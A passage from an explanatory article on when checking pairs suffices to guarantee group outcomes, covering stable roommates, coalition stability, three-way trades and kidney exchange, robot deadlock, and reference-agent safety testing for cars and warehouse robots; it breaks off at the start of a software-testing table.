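Mertens's formula is a conjecture, but mathematicians have proved upper and lower limits on the probability. In 1993, Boris Pittel proved that it is at least a constant times n^(−1/2). For three decades, the best upper limit was about 82%, which left open whether the probability approaches zero. In January 2026, Chin and Michelen's *The random stable roommates problem typically has no solution* proved that it does, with an upper limit of n^(−1/17) for large n. This limit falls slowly, reaching one-half only at 131,072 people.

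Chin and Michelen's proof uses Pittel's result that the average number of stable pairings approaches √e, or about 1.65, as the group grows. They show that if a large group has one stable pairing, it usually has many. Some small sets of people can exchange roommates without making the pairing unstable, and such a group typically has roughly log n separate sets like this. Each set can make its exchange or not, so the number of stable pairings doubles with each set and grows as a power of n. Since the average stays near 1.65, most large groups must have no stable pairing.

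Most of these groups come close to stability. *On random stable partitions* (Pittel, 2018) shows that in a group of n people, all but at most about n^(1/4) log n can usually be paired so that no two of those paired would leave their partners for each other. There is also usually a way to pair everyone that leaves roughly n^(3/4) or fewer such blocking pairs, out of about n²/2 possible pairs.

People rarely know everyone in a large group, and who knows whom affects the chance of a stable pairing. In Mertens's simulations of people on a line who rank only those within a few places of them, the probability of a stable pairing falls by about 3% with each added person, because a longer line has more places where a small odd ring can form. If acquaintances are instead scattered at random, with a fixed average number per person, the number of small rings doesn't grow with the group. The probability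 levels off, at about 68% when that average is ten.

All these figures are for preferences that are independent and random. Real preferences often overlap, as when many students dislike living with smokers, so we can't infer from these figures how often an actual dormitory will have a stable arrangement.

### When a trio would leave but no pair would

In the roommates problem, every blocking coalition is a pair. When larger groups can form, an arrangement can be unstable even if no pair would gain by deviating. Suppose each of three agents gets 1 by working alone, 0.9 in a pair and 2 in a trio. If all three work alone, nobody wants to form a pair, because that would reduce their payoff. But all three would gain by forming the trio.

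The group has a stable arrangement, the trio itself, but agents who consider only pairs may never find it. They would have to accept a loss on the way from working alone to working together, or all move at once.

An arrangement is **q-size core stable** if no group of up to q agents would leave it. In this example, working alone is 2-size core stable but not 3-size core stable. The example extends to any larger number of agents if each agent gets 1 alone, 0.9 in any group of two or more that leaves someone out, and 2 when everybody joins. Working alone is then q-size core stable for every q below the total number of agents, but it is still unstable because all the agents together would leave it.

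In *Quantifying Core Stability Relaxations in Hedonic Games*, Demeulemeester and Peters (2024) ask how much agents can gain by forming a larger group when no group of q or fewer agents would leave. They study games in which each agent gets 0 alone and its payoff in a group depends on how much it values each of the other members. The values are symmetric, so Ann values Bob as much as Bob values Ann.

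In these games, a 2-size core stable arrangement always exists. We pair the two agents with the highest positive value for each other, repeat with those who remain until no pair has positive value, and leave everyone else alone. Two agents who aren't paired together can't both gain by pairing up instead, because either their value for each other is zero or negative, or at least one of them already has a partner of at least equal value.

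Symmetry also limits what larger groups can gain. Suppose no pair would leave, and consider a possible group of m agents. Let Ann be the member with the highest current payoff, u. If Ann would gain by pairing with some other member, that member would gain too, because both would get the same payoff from the pair and the other member now has no more than Ann. But then the pair would leave. So Ann can't gain by pairing with anyone in the group. What this implies for the whole group depends on how agents combine their values for the other members:

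- **Average over the other members.** Ann's value for each of them is at most u, so the average is too. Ann has no reason to join, and checking pairs is enough to establish full stability.
- **Total.** Ann can get at most (m − 1)u, so the possible gain grows with the size of the group.
- **Total divided by m.** A pair now gives each member only half of their value for each other, so Ann may value each member at up to 2u. Ann's payoff in the group is therefore at most 2(m − 1)/m times u, which is always less than double.

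For larger q, Demeulemeester and Peters prove the following limits on how many times its current payoff every member of a departing group can get:

| Payoff in a group of m | Limit if no group of up to q would leave |
|---|---|
| Average over the other members | 1 (no gain) |
| Total | 1 + ⌊(m − 2)/(q − 1)⌋ |
| Total divided by m | 1 + ⌊(m − 2)/(q − 1)⌋/m |

The brackets mean rounding down. If no group of up to three would leave, a group of nine could at most quadruple its members' payoffs when payoffs are totals, but could raise them by at most a third when the totals are divided by m. With division by m, the limit is always below q/(q − 1), so if no group of up to 11 agents would leave, no larger group can give all its members a gain of 10% or more. The paper shows that both limits are the best possible when q is 2, 3 or 4.

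When totals are divided by m, rounding can make the maximum gain smaller for a larger group. With q = 3, a group of four can gain up to 25%, but a group of five can gain at most 20%. Suppose each agent currently gets 1, and any two agents value each other at 1 or 2. No three agents can all value each other at 2, because each would get 4/3 as a trio. Four agents can sit in a square and value their neighbors at 2 and the agent opposite at 1, which gives each of them (2 + 2 + 1)/4 = 1.25. Among five agents, avoiding a forbidden trio means that at least one agent values no more than two others at 2, so that agent gets at most (2 + 2 + 1 + 1)/5 = 1.2.

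None of these limits applies if values can be asymmetric. Suppose Ann values only Bob, Bob values only Cory, and Cory values only Ann, each at 1,000, and each of them now gets 1. Ann would gain from pairing with Bob, but Bob would get nothing, and the same problem arises in the other two pairs, so no pair leaves. As a trio, each would get 1,000, and raising that value makes the gain as large as we like. The same pattern can appear when people trade goods in a ring.

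The example with payoffs of 1, 0.9 and 2 lies outside the limits for another reason. Its trio payoff isn't based on the agents' value to each other in pairs, so it could just as well be 200. Pairwise test results limit what a larger group can gain only if the group's payoff is connected to them in some way.

### Two-sided matching

Gale and Shapley proved that a stable pairing always exists when each pair must include one member from each of two groups, such as students and colleges or workers and employers. In their method, called **deferred acceptance**, members of one group make offers in order of preference. Members of the other group each hold the best offer they have received so far and reject the rest. When the offers stop, they accept the offers they hold.

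Suppose Ann and Cory each have an apartment with a spare room, while Bob and Dan each need a room. Their preferences are the same as in the first roommates table. Ann and Cory both make an offer to Bob, who holds Cory's and rejects Ann's. Ann then makes an offer to Dan, and the process ends with Bob in Cory's apartment and Dan in Ann's. In the original problem, Ann and Cory would have left this arrangement to live together, but here neither of them is looking for a room.

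To see why the result is always stable, suppose Ann prefers Bob to her own tenant. She must have made Bob an offer earlier, which he rejected for a better one. Bob only replaces an offer with one he likes more, so he still prefers his final match to Ann.

Tan's theorem gives another explanation. Any ring of more than one person alternates between the two sides, so it has an even number of people and can be split into pairs. The only possible odd rings are single people, who stay unmatched when the two sides are unequal in size or some people find each other unacceptable.

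The two sides can have opposite preferences over stable pairings. In Gale and Shapley's example with three men and three women, if the men make the offers, every man gets his first choice and every woman her last. If the women make the offers, the reverse happens. A third stable pairing gives everyone their second choice. In general, deferred acceptance gives everyone on the side making the offers the best partner they could have in any stable pairing.

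### Top coalitions

Another condition applies to groups of any size and doesn't require two sides. A **top coalition** of a set of agents is a group within that set that each of its members likes at least as much as any other group they could form within the set. The game has the top-coalition property if every set of agents contains a top coalition. *Core in a simple coalition formation game* (Sönmez, Banerjee and Konishi, 2001) proves that this property guarantees a stable arrangement when each agent's payoff depends only on who is in its group.

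We can build the arrangement by forming a top coalition from all the agents, then another from those who remain, and so on. Nobody in the first coalition can gain by leaving. Members of the second could gain only by joining someone from the first, who would refuse. The same reasoning applies to every later coalition.

With payoffs of 1 alone, 0.9 in a pair and 2 in a trio, the game has the top coalition property, because the trio is the top coalition of all three agents and each member alone is a top coalition of any pair. Gale and Shapley's roommates don't have the property, because Ann's first choice is Bob, Bob's is Cory and Cory's is Ann. If roommates valued each other symmetrically and everyone preferred sharing to being alone, the pair with the highest value would always be a top coalition. A cycle like Ann, Bob and Cory's would be impossible, since each pair would have to be worth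 more than the one before it, and the first more than the last.

The property also holds whenever every group must divide its earnings equally, because the group with the highest earnings per person is then a top coalition. This rule makes even the 300-dollar problem stable. If any two people agree first, say Ann and Bob, they get 150 each. Cory gets nothing and can't tempt either of them away by offering 200, because every pair must split equally.

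Sönmez and colleagues show that a stable arrangement may not exist even if agents care only about the size of their group, or if each agent's payoff is the total of its values for the other members. But a game can be stable without the top-coalition property. The four people in the second roommates table have no top coalition, since no two of them are each other's first choice, but they have two stable pairings.

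## Trades that need three parties

Three people can sometimes make a trade that benefits all of them even when no two of them can. This is the reverse of most of the examples so far, in which every pair passed but the group failed. Suppose Ann has an apple and wants bread, Bob has bread and wants cheese, and Cory has cheese and wants an apple. Bob has what Ann wants, but he doesn't want her apple. The other two pairs have the same problem, so no two of them can make a swap that benefits both. All three get what they want if Bob gives his bread to Ann, Cory gives his cheese to Bob, and Ann gives her apple to Cory.

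The rule that every subgroup of a compatible group is also compatible doesn't apply here, because each person brings a good and so adds possible outcomes, like the third person needed to carry a table too heavy for two. Ann and Bob can divide an apple and a loaf in four ways, none of which gives Bob the cheese he wants. Three people can divide three goods in 27 ways, one of which satisfies everyone. If each pair could also use the absent person's good, every pair would be compatible.

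Two ordinary swaps would also work if Bob accepted something he doesn't want. He could trade his bread for Ann's apple and then trade the apple for Cory's cheese. The first swap leaves Bob worse off until he makes the second, and if Cory finds an apple elsewhere in the meantime, Bob is left with an apple he doesn't want. A check that requires every swap to benefit both people would reject the first swap.

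### Adding money

Money solves Bob's problem. *Direct Exchange in Linear Economies* (Flåm and Gramstad, 2011) works through a ring of this kind in which each person values the good they want at $3, their own at $2 and the remaining one at $1. If Ann and Bob swap goods, Ann gains $1 and Bob loses $1, so they have no net gain to share. But if Ann buys Bob's bread for $2.50, each gains 50 cents, because the bread is worth $3 to her and $2 to him.

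Bob can then buy the cheese from Cory for $2.50, and Cory can buy the apple from Ann for the same price. Ann has her money back, and each person is $1 better off overall. Every sale involved only two people and benefited both. Only Ann needed money at the start, because Bob and Cory could spend what they had just received.

The amount of money matters if the goods can't be divided. Suppose each person has only 1 dollar. Nobody will sell a whole good for that, and if Ann offers Bob her apple plus her dollar, the dollar makes up for his loss but cancels her gain. But if Bob can slice the loaf, Ann can buy two-fifths of it for 1 dollar. The dollar can then go around the ring repeatedly until everyone has what they want.

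Money doesn't always make people willing to trade in separate deals. Roth, Sönmez and Ünver (2007), in *Efficient Kidney Exchange*, discuss an example from the economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote in 1876 about the difficulty of finding two people who each own what the other wants. One homeowner wants another's house, but the second owner is unlikely to want the first's. Roth and colleagues point out that the second owner may refuse to sell even for money if there is no suitable third house to move to.

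### When pairs are enough

An allocation (who holds what) is **pairwise optimal** if no two people can make an exchange in which one gains and the other doesn't lose. It is **Pareto optimal** if no exchange among any number of people makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Ann, Bob and Cory's original holdings are pairwise optimal but not Pareto optimal.

The economist Allan Feldman proved in 1973 that a pairwise optimal allocation is also Pareto optimal if there is some good that everyone holds and values. That good, which could be salt or firewood, serves as money.

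To see why, suppose everyone has some money and no two people can gain by trading. If someone who has bread would pay less for a little more of it than somebody else would, the two could gain by trading, because the buyer has money to pay with. So everyone who has bread would pay the same amount for a little more, and nobody without bread would pay more than that. We can call that amount the price of bread, and find a price for every other good in the same way.

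Now consider any small exchange among any number of people. What each person receives is worth at most its price to them, and what they give up is worth exactly its price. Each person's gain is therefore at most

price of what they receive − price of what they give up

One person receives whatever another gives up, so these differences add up to zero across the group, and nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. The result extends to large exchanges if the amount people will give up for an extra unit of a good never rises as they get more of it.

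Goldman and Starr (1982), in *Pairwise, t-Wise, and Pareto Optimalities*, show that it isn't enough for most people to hold the same good. In terms of the barter example, suppose these are the holdings, with one unit of each good:

| Person | Holds | Value of one more unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Bread and an apple | Bread 2, apple 1, cheese 0 |
| Bob | Cheese and bread | Cheese 2, bread 1, apple 0 |
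| Cory | An apple and cheese | Apple 2, cheese 1, bread 0 |

Two of the three people hold each good, and every pair has a good in common. Ann would still like some of Bob's bread, but she would give up only some of her apple for it, and apple is worthless to him. The same problem prevents the other two pairs from trading. If all three pass a little of their second-favorite good around the ring, each gives up something worth 1 per unit and receives something worth 2.

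Trading in pairs is also enough if one person holds some of every good, as Trout Rader proved in 1968. Suppose a shopkeeper has apples, bread and cheese and values them equally. The shopkeeper can give Ann bread for her apple, Bob cheese for his bread, and Cory an apple for his cheese. Everyone else gains, and the shopkeeper ends with the same stock. Goldman and Starr prove that Feldman's and Rader's results are mirror images, because swapping the roles of people and goods in the theory doesn't change which group sizes are enough.

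### Checking groups of t traders

When nothing serves as money, people may have to form larger groups to find a beneficial trade. *Edgeworth Trading on Networks* (Cassese and Pin, 2018) recounts the objection that only a very large group may have such a trade, and that the cost of organizing the group may prevent it. The paper also cites a proof that if any group has a beneficial trade, some pair has one. The example of Ann, Bob and Cory contradicts this unless the proof assumes some condition on what people own.

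Goldman and Starr call an allocation **t-wise optimal** if no group of t people can improve it by exchanging what they hold. They show that t-wise optimality guarantees Pareto optimality if either of these conditions holds:

- At most t − 2 people lack some particular good.
- Some person lacks at most t − 2 goods.

When t = 2, these are Feldman's and Rader's conditions. If 1,000 people trade and all but three have money, checking groups of five is enough. In the table of holdings above, all but one person has each good, so the required group size is three.

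Groups as large as the number of goods are always enough, however many people there are. Suppose eight people pass goods around a ring, and both Ann and Dan receive bread. If the two people who supply them switch recipients, the ring splits into two smaller ones, and everyone still receives the same good as before. If Ann was the one supplying Dan's bread, she can keep her own instead. We can repeat this until no two people in a ring receive the same good, so no ring has more people than there are goods. The full proof also handles unequal amounts.

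This limit can't be lowered in general. If n people each own a different good and each wants only the next person's, no group smaller than n can make a beneficial trade.

These conditions depend only on who owns what, which is easier to observe than what people want. For any given holdings, Goldman and Starr prove that if groups of t are not sufficient for all preferences, there are some preferences for which no group of t can gain but a group of t + 1 can. So if a triple can never gain when no pair can, whatever people want, then neither can a larger group. They leave open exactly which holdings make groups of t sufficient.

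### Kidney exchange

Patients who need a kidney often have a relative or friend who is willing to give one but is medically incompatible. In the United States, a 1984 law bans buying and selling kidneys, so these patients can't use money to help them trade. A kidney also can't be divided or kept until a better offer comes along.

The first barrier is blood type. Type A blood contains a protein called A, type B contains B, type AB contains both and type O contains neither. A patient can't accept a kidney with a protein that their own blood lacks:

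| Patient's blood type | Acceptable donor types |
|---|---|
| O | O |
| A | A or O |
| B | B or O |
| AB | Any |

A patient may also have antibodies against a donor's other proteins, which makes their tissues incompatible even if their blood types match. Earlier transplants, blood transfusions and pregnancies can produce these antibodies. Roth and colleagues report that about 11% of random patient-donor pairs are incompatible this way, compared with about 33% of pairs in which a woman's donor is her husband.

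In a **two-way exchange**, two patients swap donors. A type A patient with a type B donor can swap with a type B patient whose donor is type A. In a **three-way exchange**, each donor gives to the next patient around a ring of three. Roth and colleagues describe a case in which only the three-way exchange works:

| Patient and donor | Patient's type | Donor's type | Who can take the donor's kidney |
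|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | Patient 2 |
| 2 | B | A | Patient 3 |
| 3 | A | A | Patient 1 |

Patient 1 has antibodies against donor 2, so they can't swap with patient 2. Patient 3 has antibodies against their own donor. Blood types or antibodies rule out a swap between any two of the patients, but all three can get a kidney in a three-way trade. They are in the same position as Ann, Bob and Cory with their apple, bread and cheese.

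Three-way exchange also makes better use of type O donors. These donors are scarce among incompatible pairs because their blood type suits every patient, so they can usually give directly to their intended recipient. Suppose a type B patient has antibodies against their type O donor. In a two-way exchange, the O donor gives to an O patient, whose type B donor gives to the B patient, which makes two transplants. A three-way exchange makes three transplants, because the O donor gives to an O patient whose type A donor gives to an A patient, whose type B donor gives to the original B patient.

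### How much longer exchanges add

Roth and colleagues used US data on blood types, antibodies and the share of donors who are spouses to simulate groups of patients with incompatible donors who were not blood relatives. They generated 500 groups each of 25, 50 and 100 patient-donor pairs and calculated the largest number of patients who could receive a kidney. These are the averages:

| Pairs in the group | Two-way only | Up to three-way | Up to four-way | Any length |
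|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.86 | 11.27 | 11.82 | 11.99 |
| 50 | 21.79 | 27.27 | 27.99 | 28.09 |
| 100 | 49.71 | 59.71 | 60.35 | 60.39 |

Allowing three-way exchanges raised the number of transplants by 27% in groups of 25 and by 20% in groups of 100. Also allowing all longer exchanges added less than one transplant on average, regardless of group size. In groups of 100, four-way exchanges were enough to reach the maximum in 485 of the 500 simulations. Most patients who remained unmatched were type O with type A or B donors.

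Longer exchanges add so little because there are only four blood types. In a ring of five pairs, at least two patients have the same type, so the donors who give to them can switch recipients and split the ring, as the suppliers of bread did. But if one of these patients' donors was giving to the other, the switch leaves a patient with their own donor, whose blood type is suitable but whose tissue is not. Roth and colleagues prove that if no patient has antibodies against anyone else's donor, that pair can always join another exchange in a large enough pool, so exchanges of up to four pairs are enough. The result still holds almost exactly in the simulations, which include such antibodies.

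The figures are for a program that collects all the pairs before matching them. When Roth and colleagues simulated carrying out each exchange as soon as it became possible, groups of 100 averaged 46.09 transplants with two-way exchanges, 52.39 with exchanges of up to three and 54.36 with no limit. Waiting to match everyone together with a limit of three produced more transplants than acting immediately with no limit.

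### Donor chains and the British program

Someone who offers a kidney without a particular patient in mind can start a **chain** by giving to a patient whose own donor then gives to another patient, and so on. The last donor typically gives to someone on the general waiting list. A chain is easier to arrange than a ring because the last donor's kidney doesn't need to suit the first patient.

The United Kingdom's program uses both methods. It has more than 250 participants in each round of matching, according to *Landscape of current practices and future perspectives in living donor kidney donation*. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2025) lists 810 transplants from April 2021 to March 2025, none of them in an exchange or chain of more than three:

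| Arrangement | Transplants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way exchange | 120 | 15% |
| Three-way exchange | 172 | 21% |
| Chain of two transplants | 260 | 32% |
| Chain of three transplants | 258 | 32% |

More than half of these transplants were in groups of three. Chains have since become less common. In the year to March 2025, 25 donors started one, compared with 49 two years earlier. A 2026 paper from NHS Blood and Transplant attributes the decline to a 2024 change in how the program scores hard-to-match patients, which directed more of these donors to high-priority patients instead.

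### Why programs limit the length

Donors take part on the condition that their own patient gets a kidney. If the operations in a ring were done one after another, a donor could back out once their patient had received one. Another patient would then go without a transplant, and that patient's donor would have no kidney left to trade. Surgeons therefore do all the operations at the same time: four for a two-way exchange, six for a three-way and eight for a four-way. Chains carry less of this risk because each patient can receive a kidney before their donor gives one.

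A longer exchange is also more likely to fall through, since one illness or late test result can stop the whole exchange. If each transplant independently had a 90% chance of being possible on the day, a two-way exchange would go ahead 81% of the time, a three-way exchange 73% and a four-way exchange 66%. In the British program, 71% of the transplants identified between April 2021 and March 2025 went ahead.

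Computation is less of an obstacle. A fast method finds the largest possible set of two-way exchanges, but the problem becomes hard once three-way exchanges are allowed. Roth and colleagues found that standard optimization software could still solve it for groups of realistic size. They planned to search only for two-way and three-way exchanges in New England's program, at least at first, because allowing four-way exchanges added so little.

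## Robots and vehicles tested in pairs or against a reference

A ring of three lets people trade when no two of them could, but it can also bring three robots to a halt. Suppose a warehouse has three zones, a, b and c, each with room for one robot. Every robot needs two zones to do its job. It keeps the first while it waits for the second, and leaves both when the job is done:

| Robot | First zone | Second zone |
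|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | b | c |
| 3 | c | a |

No two of these robots can block each other permanently:

- Robots 1 and 2 compete only for b. If robot 2 takes it first, robot 1 waits, but robot 2 can still get c, finish and leave.
- Robots 2 and 3 compete only for c. If robot 3 takes it first, robot 2 waits until robot 3 has used a and left.
- Robots 1 and 3 compete only for a. If robot 1 takes it first, robot 3 waits until robot 1 has used b and left.

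If the other robot gets the contested zone instead, it then has both its zones and can finish.

With all three present, robot 1 can take a, robot 2 can take b and robot 3 can take c. Robot 1 then waits for robot 2, robot 2 for robot 3, and robot 3 for robot 1, so none of them ever moves again (a **deadlock**). If the next robot to move is chosen at random from those able to move, deadlock happens one time in three, so even a test with all three robots may miss it.

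The robots' goals are compatible, because all three can finish if they go one at a time. The deadlock comes from the rule each robot follows for taking zones. In a ring of n robots and n zones, all n can likewise deadlock but no smaller group can, so the n robots are a minimal conflict group if "conflict" means that a deadlock is possible.

### Circular waiting and a fixed order

Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, list four conditions that hold in every deadlock, whether it involves programs, machines or cars:

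- Only one user can have a resource at a time.
- Users keep what they have while they wait for more.
- Nobody can take a resource away from a user who still needs it.
- There is a circular wait, in which each user has something that the next one is waiting for.

Their traffic example is a square of one-way streets with a car stuck at each corner, each waiting for the space the next car occupies.

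When there is only one of each resource and the first three conditions hold, a circular wait always means deadlock, but it may not if some resources are interchangeable. Suppose zone b has room for two robots, and a fourth robot is using the second space and needs nothing else. Robots 1, 2 and 3 can still form a circular wait, but it ends when the fourth robot leaves and robot 1 takes its space.

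One way to prevent deadlock is to put the zones in a fixed order, say a, b, c, and require every robot to take its earlier zone first. Robot 3 must then take a before c, so robots 1 and 3 both start with a, and one of them has to wait without holding anything.

The rule works for any number of robots and zones. The robot that holds the latest zone in the order can only be waiting for a later one, which no robot holds, so it can go ahead. Each maker can check that its own robot obeys the rule without knowing anything about the others, so nobody needs to test the robots in pairs or larger groups.

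With a fixed order, a robot may have to reserve a zone long before it needs it. If robot 3's route goes through c before a, it must keep a empty while it works in c. Coffman and colleagues credit this method to Havender, along with two others. A robot can take all its zones at once, or it can give up the zones it has whenever it can't get the next one. IBM's OS/360 operating system assigned storage, devices and data to each step of a job in a fixed order, but programs could still make other requests while running, and those could create a circular wait.

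### What carries over from pairs to the whole system

Some properties of pairs do carry over to the whole group. Computer scientists have studied this for processes, programs that run at the same time and share data. Twenty processes with ten possible states each have up to 10²⁰ combined states, too many to examine one by one. *Synthesis of concurrent systems with many similar processes* (Attie and Emerson, 1998) avoids this by analyzing a single pair of typical processes and using the result as a template for any number of similar ones. *Synthesis of Large Dynamic Concurrent Programs from Dynamic Specifications* (Attie, 2008) extends the method to processes that differ from each other and to new processes that join while the system is running.

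In this method, each pair of processes that interact has its own set of rules. A process can make a move only if the rules of every pair it belongs to allow the move. Anything that can never happen when a pair runs alone therefore can't happen to that pair in the larger system. For example, if the rules for robots 1 and 2 never let both be in zone b at once, adding robot 3 can delay them but can't put them both there.

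Freedom from deadlock doesn't carry over in this way, because it requires that some move always be possible. When each robot holds its first zone, the rules for robots 1 and 2 allow robot 2 to take c, since robot 1 doesn't need it. The rules for robots 2 and 3 forbid this, since robot 3 is already there. Each pair's rules allow one of its robots to move, but the rules for another pair that includes that robot forbid the move, so no robot can move.

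Attie therefore adds the condition that after a process moves, it must either have another move available or not be blocking any other process. The three robots break this condition. If robot 2 holds b and robot 3 is waiting in c, then once robot 1 takes a, it blocks robot 3 and has no move of its own. When each process has only one possible next move, we can check the condition on three processes at a time: the one that has just moved, one that it might block and one that might block it. This check detects a possible deadlock in a ring of any length, even though a ring of 20 robots can deadlock only if all 20 are present.

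Meeting the condition rules out deadlock, but robots can break it without being at risk of deadlock. Suppose robot 3 needs c and then a fourth zone, d, instead of a. All three robots now take zones in alphabetical order, so they can't deadlock. But if robot 1 is waiting in a and robot 3 is in c, robot 2 breaks the condition by taking b, because it blocks robot 1 and has to wait for robot 3.

Guarantees that something will eventually happen need a further condition. Suppose robot 2 needs permission from both robot 1 and robot 3 to move. Robots 1 and 3 may each give permission repeatedly but never at the same time, so robot 2 never moves. Attie rules this out by requiring that, in each pair, a process that keeps running must at some point permanently stop blocking the other. The proof also assumes that the system schedules processes fairly.

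Attie (2008), in *Finite-state concurrent programs can be expressed pairwise*, compares the number of steps needed to check pairwise properties and deadlock in K processes with N states each. Checking the pairwise properties takes a number of steps roughly proportional to K²N². The faster of two deadlock tests examines triples and takes a number of steps roughly proportional to K³N³ times the largest number of moves a process can choose between. For 20 processes with ten states each, K²N² is 40,000 and K³N³ is 8 million.

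The same paper proves that any program with a finite number of states can be rewritten so that all its rules concern pairs. However, the rewriting starts by listing all the combined states of the original program, which the method was meant to avoid. The new program also gives the pairs copies of the data that all the processes originally shared, so each pair, like the coordinator who holds all the shared variables, has information about the rest of the group.

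A test for deadlock that is both fast and exact is unlikely to exist. Attie and Chockler, in *Efficiently verifiable conditions for deadlock-freedom of large concurrent programs*, note that the problem is NP-hard even for programs of a restricted form, and offer two fast but inexact tests. Attie, Bensalem and colleagues (2013), in *An Abstract Framework for Deadlock Prevention in BIP*, offer a test that is also inexact. It examines parts of a system, and the size of those parts depends on how components connect locally, not on the total number of components.

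### Three cars and one reference

Pairwise methods need access to both agents in each pair, but car makers keep their designs confidential, and some of the cars that will share the road don't exist yet. Li and colleagues therefore study a system in which a regulator publishes one or more **reference agents**, called the "seed", and each developer tests its own agent against them. Similarly, a United Nations regulation already specifies how other cars will cut in front of an automated lane-keeping system during a test.

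Their first case is a line of cars traveling at the same speed with equal gaps. The first car brakes as hard as it can, and each of the others brakes after a delay. Suppose the speed is 20 meters per second, the gaps are 20 meters and every car has a delay of 0.5 seconds. A car that brakes at b m/s² needs 20²/(2b) meters to stop once it starts braking:

| Car | Braking rate | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|
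| Gentle | 4 m/s² | 50 m |
| Reference | 5 m/s² | 40 m |
| Hard-braking | 6.5 m/s² | 30.8 m |

The car behind travels another 10 meters before it reacts, so the gap when both have stopped is

20 + braking distance of the car in front − 10 − braking distance of the car behind

When the car behind brakes harder, the gap may be smaller for a moment while both are still moving. The smallest gaps are:

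| In front | Behind | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Gentle | 0 m |
| Gentle | Reference | 17.5 m |
| Reference | Hard-braking | 17.3 m |
| Hard-braking | Reference | 0.8 m |
| Gentle | Hard-braking | 18.7 m |
| Hard-braking | Gentle | Collision |

The paper counts a gap of zero as safe, so both new cars pass every test with the reference car. Each is also safe behind a copy of itself, with a gap of 10 meters. But when the gentle car follows the hard-braking one, it needs 9.2 meters more than it has and hits the other car at about 8.6 meters per second (31 kilometers per hour).

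The collision happens between two cars that nobody tested together, so this is not a case in which every pair is safe but a group of three isn't. Each car brakes at its own rate once it reacts to the car ahead, so the gap between two neighbors depends only on those two. Li and colleagues therefore look for collisions only between adjacent cars. A line of any length would be safe if every two cars passed the test in both orders and each car passed it behind its own copy.

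A car passes the test against the reference if its braking distance is within 10 meters of the reference's 40 meters, or between 30 and 50. Two cars that pass can therefore differ by up to 20 meters, but they are safe together only if they differ by at most 10. Li and colleagues illustrate the same problem with points on a plane. Two points can each be within a given distance of a reference point but on opposite sides of it, so they can be up to twice that distance apart.

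### Future-proof agents

The regulator needs a stricter standard than compatibility with the reference. An agent is **future-proof** if adding it to any compatible set that contains the reference agents keeps the set compatible. Two future-proof agents are always compatible with each other, because adding the first to the reference agents gives a compatible set, to which we can then add the second. The same argument covers any number of future-proof agents, even if their developers never communicate.

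Li and colleagues describe these agents using **maximal compatible sets**, which are compatible sets that no other agent can join. An agent passes the ordinary test if it belongs to at least one maximal compatible set containing the reference agents, and it is future-proof exactly when it belongs to every such set. An agent in every such set can join any compatible set containing the references without conflict, because that set is part of a maximal one that already includes the agent. Conversely, a future-proof agent can join any compatible set containing the references, so it must already be in the maximal ones, which no outside agent can join.

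For cars, each maximal set is like a driving convention that fixes how hard a car may brake and how far it may travel before stopping. With one reference car, a future-proof car must brake no harder than the reference, so that any car that can safely follow the reference can also safely follow it. It must also stop within the same distance as the reference, including the distance covered before reacting, so that it can safely follow any car the reference can. The stopping distance may be longer only if the car can safely follow even the hardest-braking car that could exist.

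Adding reference cars makes the ordinary test harder to pass, but it lets more cars be future-proof. Suppose some cars can brake at up to 8 m/s². These are the results for cars with a delay of 0.5 seconds:

| Braking rates of the reference cars | Rates that pass the ordinary test | Future-proof rates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 to 6.67 | 5 only |
| 5 and 4.44 | 4 to 5.71 | 4.44 to 5 |
| 5 and 4 | 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 |

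Making the gentle car a second reference excludes the hard-braking car, because the gentle car would hit it. Cars that brake at rates between 4 and 5 no longer have to be safe with hard-braking cars, so they all become future-proof. In general, each new reference agent rules out the maximal sets that don't contain it. With fewer sets left, more agents can belong to all of them.

A developer can check whether a car is future-proof using only the reference car, if the test measures the gap between the cars. When one reference car follows another, it stops with 10 meters to spare. With a single reference and these figures, a new car is future-proof exactly when the gap is at least 10 meters both when it follows the reference and when the reference follows it. The gentle car fails with a gap of 0 meters, and the hard-braking car fails with 0.8 meters. If the test recorded only whether the cars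 collided, the developer couldn't tell either of them from a future-proof car.

The guarantee assumes that we know which agents are possible. New designs that nobody considered can form new maximal sets, and an agent that was future-proof may not be compatible with all of them. The regulator can respond by adding reference agents, but Li and colleagues leave open how to choose them well.

### Warehouse robots that yield

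Their second case uses simulated robots in a warehouse with narrow corridors. Every robot takes the shortest route to its goal, but stops if another robot is in its yielding zone. The zone can be any combination of the eight cells around the robot, which gives 2⁸ = 256 designs. A robot yields for one to three time steps, chosen at random, and then moves to a free adjacent cell. A set of designs is compatible if no mixture of robots with those designs collides or takes too long.

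Of the 256 designs, 38 were compatible with copies of themselves. Of these, 18 yield to robots on the left, 16 to robots on the right, and four to robots on both sides. The 38 designs form 96 maximal compatible sets. Most of these sets contain two designs, and the largest contains five.

Much of this conflict is between pairs. A design that yields left is never compatible with one that yields right, and 288 of the 703 possible pairs combine the two. Either convention can work, as with driving on the left or right side of the road, but robots that follow different ones collide.

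The choice of references strongly affects which designs count as future-proof. One design in the group of five belongs to six maximal sets that have no other design in common, so using it as the only reference makes no other design future-proof. Adding a second design from the group leaves two possible sets and still makes no other design future-proof, whereas adding a different one leaves only the set of five and makes all five designs future-proof. The simulation recorded only whether robots collided or ran out of time, so a test against the references can certify designs only when a single maximal set remains.

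The study does not show whether three designs can conflict when every two of them are compatible. The small size of the maximal sets isn't evidence that they can. If the only compatible pairs among four designs are A with B, B with C, and C with D, the designs form three maximal sets of two because every larger group includes an incompatible pair.

A test of two designs is also different from a test of two robots. The simulated maps held four, five or six robots at once, so a test of A and B could include three robots of one design and two of the other. A failure in that test might occur only with all five robots, for example if they form a ring in which each waits for the next. To tell these possibilities apart, we would need tests with only two robots, and a list of the groups of three designs that fail even though all their pairs pass.

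### How many settings trigger a software failure

Software testing offers measurements of how often checking pairs is enough, although they concern the settings and inputs of a program, not agents. A program might fail only when the pressure is low and the volume is high, for example, which is a failure triggered by two settings. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined 329 error reports from a NASA scientific data system and compared them with earlier studies of other software. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give the share of failures that a given number of settings or fewer can trigger:

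| Software | 1 setting | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
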